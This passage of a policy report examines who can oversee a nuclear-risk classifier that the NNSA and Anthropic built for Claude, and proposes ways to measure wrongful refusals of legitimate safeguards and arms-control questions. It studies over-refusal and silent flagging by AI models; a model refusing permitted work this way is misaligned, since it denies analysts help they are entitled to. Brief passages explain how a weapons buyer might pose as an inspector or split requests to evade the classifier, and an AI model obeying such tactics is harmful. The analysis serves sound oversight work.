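| Private evaluators | None | Usually none | Their own studies; company-funded work if the contract allows | Wrongful refusals; dangerous answers outside secret subjects |
| Courts and freedom-of-information requests | Can order an agency to release records | A judge can examine secret records in private | Rulings and released records | Process |

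Congress has the broadest powers. A committee could require both the NNSA and Anthropic to hand over the indicators and the test results, and members do not need security clearances to read secret material. In practice, they depend on a few cleared staff, who also oversee warheads and multibillion-dollar factories. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers criticized the government's "ad-hoc" strategy for AI more generally while officials were working with companies on secret safety measures.

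The NNSA's head asked DOE's inspector general to look into James Doyle's dismissal. The office investigates waste, fraud and mismanagement, so it could find out whether officials had broken a rule or hidden a conflict of interest with an AI supplier. It would be unusual for the office to investigate a list that was honest but too cautious. Its independence from the President is also limited, because the President can dismiss an inspector general, as Trump did with DOE's in January 2025.

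The bodies that review secrecy classification have no obvious reason to rule on the NNSA's list, which the agency wrote so that people without clearances could read it. DOE's Office of Classification decides whether nuclear information is Restricted Data. An interagency panel hears appeals about many other government secrets but has no authority over Restricted Data. Keeping a document unpublished without making it secret would be a very effective way for an official to avoid their scrutiny, though the NNSA had a practical reason to write the list this way.

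CAISI has access to more developers than any other government tester. But under the agreement between the two departments, it relies on DOE and the NNSA for nuclear tests, so it can't independently assess their nuclear work. It also has little reason to count wrongful refusals, because its agreements are about risks to national security.

Private evaluators can check the boundary without anyone's permission, as Weidener and colleagues did in biology. But nuclear analysts who send hundreds of questions about hiding enrichment could lose their accounts. One company suspended a GAO investigator's account after the tests. GAO can recover from a suspension more easily than an institute with three staff can.

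Anyone, including a foreigner, can ask the NNSA for records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency can withhold secrets and some restricted information about weapons. It might also argue, reasonably, that publishing the indicators would help people evade the classifier, but that may not be enough in court. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of one exemption, which agencies had used to withhold internal material that could help people get around the rules. The NNSA would need another ground, for example that the indicators count as Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information.

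A requester might do better to ask for the agreement with Anthropic and the emails about who reviewed the benign prompts. These records would help establish which NNSA office did the work, without revealing how to avoid a flag. The NNSA might still refuse or black out much of the text, and a lawsuit over such a request can take years. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Anthropic's files, so a requester can't use it to find out how many conversations the company flagged.

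### State laws and European powers

New laws on advanced AI give governments some power over developers' nuclear protections. Because these laws are designed to prevent disasters, they are most useful for checking whether models give dangerous answers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Those risks include a model that gives expert-level help with making a nuclear weapon. The framework Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with the law covered nuclear threats, but the company dropped them from its scaling policy two months later. If a developer promised a nuclear classifier in its plan and then switched it off, California could seek a fine of up to $1 million.

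California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a user could find in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't cite the law as the reason its chatbot refuses to repeat a published estimate of how long an enrichment plant would need to make material for a bomb. But the law doesn't require the chatbot to answer, and a cautious company may prefer to refuse.

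California also protects employees who report certain dangers. An Anthropic engineer who believed the classifier was missing catastrophic risks could report this to the state without losing her job for it. The law would probably not protect a colleague who believed the classifier flagged too many IAEA safeguards analysts, unless the company had also broken the law.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the idea of regular outside audits. An auditor might establish whether a company follows its own safety plan, which would be useful when nobody outside the company can see its classifier.

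The state laws may not last. The White House wants Congress to override state laws on AI, according to AGORA's database entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, which listed the plan as a proposal in July 2026. If Congress agreed, developers might no longer have to publish anything about nuclear risk.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed lists nuclear weapons among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess.

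The Commission could use these powers to ask Anthropic for the risk indicators. Anthropic might reply that its agreement with the NNSA or American controls on nuclear information prevent it from sharing them. European officials would also have trouble judging the answers to nuclear questions, because they have no general access to American secrets. France has weapons scientists who could help, but it is hardly more willing than the United States to share nuclear secrets.

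These difficulties matter less for wrongful refusals. The Commission wouldn't need to know any secrets to test whether a model answers ordinary questions from European safeguards analysts. However, the main duties for the most advanced models are to assess and reduce serious risks. A Commission official could argue that a model adds to nuclear risk if its refusals hinder IAEA safeguards work, but this would be a creative use of rules that lawmakers wrote to stop models from doing harm.

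### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

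This could give an outsider a first look at the nuclear classifier. But the monitoring clause, as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, covers "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The word "like" leaves room for nuclear risk, but a company could cite its absence from the examples as a reason to leave it out. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or testing method, so the companies may also choose their own.

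The auditors are to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The accord does not ask them to question the NNSA's list, so they could approve a nuclear classifier that follows the list exactly, even if the list is too broad.

The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board, and the accord does not appear to require the company to publish them. Outside analysts could therefore learn that an audit took place but not what the auditor found.

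Outsiders also have trouble checking the government's voluntary vetting of new models under Trump's June executive order. The framework for these reviews was confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Trump in September to release it. The reviews are about cyberattacks, so the framework may not cover nuclear questions. But the advocates had to ask for the framework before they could judge the reviews, much as nuclear analysts would have to ask for the NNSA's list.

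### Does anyone have to measure wrongful refusals?

The American and European rules above do not appear to require developers to measure how often their models refuse legitimate questions. Developers measure this anyway because refusals annoy customers, but they choose the test questions and decide what to publish.

China does have such a requirement. Its 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, sets safety requirements for chatbots and other AI services that generate content for the public. Developers must keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second.

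The standard is part of China's censorship system, so its list of questions to refuse isn't a useful guide for anyone else. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the 5 percent limit keeps a cautious developer from refusing every question that touches on politics. A regulator elsewhere could use the same method without adopting the censorship.

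Even so, such a test would not help nuclear analysts much unless it included their questions. If five of the 500 legitimate questions were about IAEA safeguards, a model could refuse all five and still have an overall refusal rate of 1 percent, well below the Chinese limit.

### What can a refused user do?

A researcher who gets a refusal from a chatbot can rephrase her question, mark the answer as unhelpful or try another company's model, but she generally cannot appeal to a person. Anthropic and OpenAI let users appeal account suspensions, which are much rarer and more serious than refusals. She can't appeal a silent flag because she doesn't know about it.

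A researcher who loses half a conversation about an enrichment plant may not be able to tell why. In the GAO study, two companies removed parts of the investigators' earlier conversations, and the investigators could not determine whether this was a safeguard or a fault, even though they had months and could interview the companies. A researcher without that time and access has much less chance of finding out.

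Privacy law may help if she lives in Europe. People there have a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and a label attached to her conversations could well count as personal data. The company might withhold the label to protect trade secrets or the workings of its filter. If she got it, she would learn that the classifier had flagged her, but probably not which indicator was responsible. Californians have a similar right.

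She could also complain to DOE's inspector general, who accepts complaints from the public, or write to her representative in Congress. But she would have to explain what the NNSA had done wrong, and the refusal she saw most likely came from Claude's training, not the agency's list.

She would face the same problem in court. A private company can generally decide what its chatbot will discuss, so she would have to argue that the government was behind the refusal. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. But Anthropic asked the NNSA to work with it and describes the partnership as voluntary.

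A month later, the Supreme Court decided a more similar case, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which two states and several social media users argued that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Court ruled against them without deciding whether the officials had acted lawfully, largely because the users could not show that this pressure had caused the platforms to restrict their posts. Those users knew which of their posts had been restricted, but an arms control researcher would have to trace a refusal to a list she has never seen, through a classifier that may not have been running.

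## How else could the boundary be set?

The NNSA could keep writing the risk indicators and still let others comment on them, test the results or read a summary. Congress could also make government testing compulsory. Most of these options would require sharing very little secret material, because the list of indicators isn't secret.

| Option | Who decides | Who sees secret material | Rough cost | How it might leak | Which analysts it helps most |
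|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed review panel | The NNSA, on the panel's advice | Cleared members | A few hundred thousand dollars a year | A member talks, or a dispute reveals which item is sensitive | Arms control and IAEA safeguards |
| Benign question set | Analysts choose the questions; developers decide what to change | Nobody | A few months' work, then updates | A pattern of refusals hints at what is on the list | Whichever groups write the questions |
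| Public statement of topics | The NNSA and the developer | NNSA staff who check the draft | Almost nothing | People probing the model learn which subjects it watches | Open-source analysts and small institutes |
| Compulsory DOE testing | Congress and the Secretary of Energy | DOE staff and cleared assessors | Much more than the others | Someone steals a model or the test results | None, unless Congress requires a count of refusals |

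### A panel to review the indicators

The NNSA could ask ten people to review its list of indicators, including former IAEA inspectors, arms control analysts and an open-source analyst. For each indicator, they would ask which legitimate questions it might flag. If one covered ways of hiding material at an enrichment plant, a former inspector could explain that inspectors learn their job by asking about this, and suggest narrower wording.

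Most of this work needs no clearance. Anthropic's engineers already read the list, so an outside analyst could presumably read it too after signing a confidentiality agreement. A reviewer would need a clearance only to challenge an item whose justification is secret. The few cleared members could review those items and tell the others only whether to keep, narrow or drop them. Even that would reveal something, since an item kept without explanation probably has a secret justification, but only a handful of people would know.

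Access to Restricted Data generally requires American citizenship, so a Brazilian inspector could do only the work that doesn't require a clearance. Serving IAEA staff might also be reluctant to help one government set rules for everyone, and retired staff would be easier to recruit.

A cheaper version would not require clearances. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) recommends regular off-the-record meetings, which civil society groups could organise, between AI developers and nuclear security experts. Case Lackner and Kara note that very few people know both fields and that such meetings would train more. Their recommendation came out of the Vienna workshops on theft and sabotage, which the Frontier Model Forum funded.

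But uncleared experts can be strict too. Case Lackner and Kara want developers to stop models from reconstructing non-public information about the layout of nuclear facilities, which they worry a model could infer from satellite images, regulatory filings and publicity material. They have good reason to worry about thieves, but open-source analysts combine the same sources in their work. A panel without an open-source analyst could easily recommend a boundary that rules out that work.

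### The biology advisory board

American biologists already have an advisory board of this kind, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. It advises the government on dual-use biology, meaning research that could help fight a disease or spread one. According to the National Institutes of Health's page on the board, it may have up to 25 voting members, from fields that include microbiology, law, intelligence and scientific publishing. Government departments also send non-voting representatives. Meetings are normally open to the public.

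The board is also cheap. NIH estimates its annual cost at $147,127, plus $43,539 for staff support. A nuclear panel would cost more because it would need clearances and secure rooms, but still only a tiny fraction of the NNSA's budget.

In its best-known case, the board recommended in December 2011 that *Science* and *Nature* leave important details out of two papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. In March 2012, after a closed meeting with a secret briefing, it changed its mind and supported publishing revised versions. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to get this result. The members may simply have found the new evidence convincing, but outsiders couldn't tell because they hadn't heard the briefing.

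NIH had funded both flu studies, and an NIH employee approves the board's meetings and agendas. The NNSA would have a similar conflict of interest if it ran a panel to review its own list. It could reduce that conflict by letting the panel choose its chair and call its own meetings.

The board has also been inactive for long periods. Under its charter, it is expected to meet about three times a year, but NIH lists only 28 meetings between June 2005 and November 2024, and none for the 32 months from May 2017 to January 2020. The true total is a little higher, because the list omits a closed meeting in March 2012. NIH names five voting members, although the board has room for 25. Developers release new models every few months, so a nuclear panel that met this rarely would be reviewing indicators for models that nobody used any more.

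Officials asked the board to look at AI models for biology and find protections that catch misuse "with minimal disruption to legitimate users". That instruction is worth copying, and nothing published about the NNSA's work with Anthropic includes a similar one. It is unclear whether the board has made progress on this, or whether the government renewed its charter, which was due to run out in April 2026, though a law requires the board to exist.

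An administration can also dismiss an advisory panel suddenly. On 24 April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board without explanation, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. Congress had founded that board in 1950, and its members served six-year terms. A panel that the NNSA created on its own would have even less protection.

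### What Britain does

Britain also has nuclear weapons and a government body that tests AI models, the AI Security Institute, which is part of the science department. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which uses the institute's former name, argued that only governments can run national security evaluations because these require very sensitive knowledge. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and "the national security community" among its partners.

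The institute publishes very little about nuclear risk. Its agenda includes work on "dual-use science" but gives no details, and says that some of the institute's methods are too sensitive to publish. When Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, explained the new name to Parliament, he gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime as examples. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. None of these accounts mentions the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's warheads. This is a guess, but its scientists may well help, perhaps through the Ministry of Defence.

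The government has been more open about who decides how much risk is too much. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a science minister, told Parliament that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence set the thresholds for harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the science department does not (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

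The Foreign Office also negotiates arms control agreements and deals with the IAEA. Britain has therefore given a share of the decision to a ministry with its own interest in verification, although it is unclear whether the ministry's arms control staff take part. The US State Department has no published role in the NNSA's list. The NNSA could ask State's arms control specialists, many of whom already have clearances, to comment without involving anyone outside government.

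British ministers may find it hard to enforce any threshold they set. Another member of Parliament asked what the government could do to stop the release of a model that might help someone build such weapons. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan mentioned procurement law and rules on chemical and biological incidents, but no power to block a release.

France and China each have weapons laboratories and companies that build advanced models, so they could have made similar arrangements. It is unclear whether either country or any other nuclear-armed state has done so, and a secret arrangement could leave no public trace.

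### Three hundred questions

In cybersecurity, the British institute builds sets of prompts that are harmful or harmless "on balance" and uses them to advise developers on what models should refuse. Outside nuclear analysts could borrow this method by writing the harmless half of a nuclear set from their own work, and developers could publish how many of those questions their models refused.

The number of questions depends on what the analysts want to prove. Suppose they want to show that a model refuses fewer than 1 percent of questions like theirs. If its true refusal rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of it answering *n* questions in a row would be 0.99^*n*. For 95 percent confidence, that chance has to be 5 percent or less:

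0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The analysts therefore need 299 questions with no refusals. If the model refuses one, they need 473 to support the same claim, and if it refuses two, 628. The test of Anthropic's classifier also used about 300 prompts, but only around 80 were benign.

A set of about 300 questions with no refusals allowed would often fail good models. A model that refuses 0.5 percent of such questions meets the 1 percent standard, but has only a 22 percent chance of answering all 299. Even a model that refuses one in a thousand would fail about a quarter of the time. With 628 questions and two refusals allowed, the one-in-a-thousand model would pass 97 percent of the time. Developers could fairly complain if the analysts published only "pass" or "fail", so the analysts should publish the number of refusals and the range of refusal rates consistent with it.

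The three groups of outside analysts would also want separate results. If each group wrote 100 of the 300 questions and the model answered them all, its true refusal rate on any one group's questions could still be as high as 3 percent. Showing that the rate was below 1 percent for every group would take about 300 questions from each, or 900 in total.

Scale AI recommends putting each prompt to a model several times, because answers vary. This would show whether a refusal was a fluke, but asking 60 questions five times tells us less than asking 300 different questions, because a model that answers a question once will probably answer it again.

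The calculation also assumes that the questions are typical of analysts' work. Almost any model would score well on a set full of treaty history. Whoever writes the questions could avoid this by taking them from projects they have finished and publishing how many came from each subject. They should keep most of the questions private, since a developer could train its model to answer published ones.

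An answer can also be useless without being a refusal. When the British institute tested models on criminal requests, it graded the answers as substantial, unsubstantial or refusals. Analysts could use the same grades to count vague answers. If a developer published only how often its model refused, the model could still look permissive while the developer's classifier silently flagged half the questions in the set.

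If writing and checking a question takes two hours, 300 questions take one person about 15 weeks. A small grant would cover it.

The NNSA could not easily check the questions. If its staff struck one out, the writers would learn that it touched on something secret, which the "no comment" rule is meant to prevent. The writers would have to work from public sources and accept objections only to whole subjects.

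A university or research institute would be a better host for the private questions than the Frontier Model Forum, because the Forum's members are the companies whose refusals the analysts would be counting. The Forum does hope to work with civil society and to design tests that need no secret information, according to its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), but the tests it has in mind are for dangerous abilities.

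The refusal figures are useful only alongside tests for dangerous answers, since a model that answered everything, including requests for weapon designs, would get a perfect score.

### A public statement of the boundary

Anthropic and the NNSA could describe the boundary in half a page without publishing the indicators. An invented version might run:

- Claude answers questions about IAEA inspection methods, treaty verification and published estimates of nuclear stockpiles.
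- It discusses only in general terms how a state might hide nuclear work from inspectors.
- It refuses requests for weapon designs and for detailed help with producing weapons material.
- Anthropic may review conversations about the last two subjects, even when Claude has answered.

A researcher could then tell whether a refusal followed policy or was a mistake. If Claude refused to explain how inspectors measure plutonium, she could cite the first line in her complaint, whereas now she has nothing to cite.

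The strongest objection to publishing the boundary is that doing so helps people get around it. A buyer for a weapons programme who reads that the model answers inspection questions will pretend to be an inspector. He will also know which subjects to avoid or split into harmless-looking pieces. The danger is greatest when publication would reveal a subject he didn't know was important, such as an obscure manufacturing step where weapons programmes get stuck.

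A statement that names only broad topics reveals little of this. Anyone who wants a bomb already knows that bomb designs are sensitive. Anthropic has said that it treats energy, medicine and policy as benign, so someone hiding their purpose can already claim one of those. A heading like "producing weapons material" can cover the obscure piece of manufacturing without naming it. This argument is convincing for broad headings but gets weaker with every detail the partners add, so the statement should probably stay about as vague as the example.

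Developers could also give vetted researchers access to a less restricted model. Officials asked the American biology board to consider checks on customers' identities, and the British institute is studying ways to give cyber defenders better access than attackers. A similar scheme would suit an established research institute with a few technical questions that no public model should answer. It would be a poor substitute for setting the ordinary boundary well, because the developer would have to choose which analysts to trust. A foreign intelligence service could also use a list of approved users to decide whose accounts to steal.

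### Compulsory testing

All of these proposals depend on the goodwill of the NNSA or a developer. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make some cooperation from developers mandatory. It covers any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer would have to take part in a new DOE testing programme and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. Releasing a model without doing so would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

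A model would not have to pass the tests. DOE would send the company a report on the risks it found. Within 360 days, it would also recommend permanent rules, possibly including licences, to Congress. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but the programme would collect data on the risk of "weaponization" by foreign adversaries and terrorists. The Secretary of Energy would almost certainly give the nuclear part to the NNSA.

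This could make things worse for outside analysts. The programme would look for dangerous behaviour but would not have to count refusals of legitimate questions, so developers would have more reason to be cautious without any added reason to be helpful. The bill calls for independent outside assessments "to the extent feasible", but these would be secret, so only cleared assessors could take part. Congress could fix much of this by adding a sentence that requires DOE to test each model on benign questions and publish the refusal rate.

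The programme would also be a tempting target for thieves, who might find the weights of several companies' best models in one department instead of having to break into each company. DOE would have to protect the weights without extra money, since the bill provides none, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes. The review also calls the bill a regulatory scheme in all but name.

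Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing for a vote on "their AI bill", which may be this one or a newer version. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and the senators would have to reintroduce theirs.

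Senate leaders have discussed another option, letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. The Commerce Department would probably still need the NNSA's help with nuclear questions. Trump has suggested he would not sign new AI rules.

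The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have independent verification organisations review developers of the largest models. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. An earlier draft called for outside audits twice a year, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

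Private reviewers would be worse than DOE at finding dangerous nuclear answers. But if Congress or a developer asked them to, they could test a model on 300 benign questions twice a year and publish the score.
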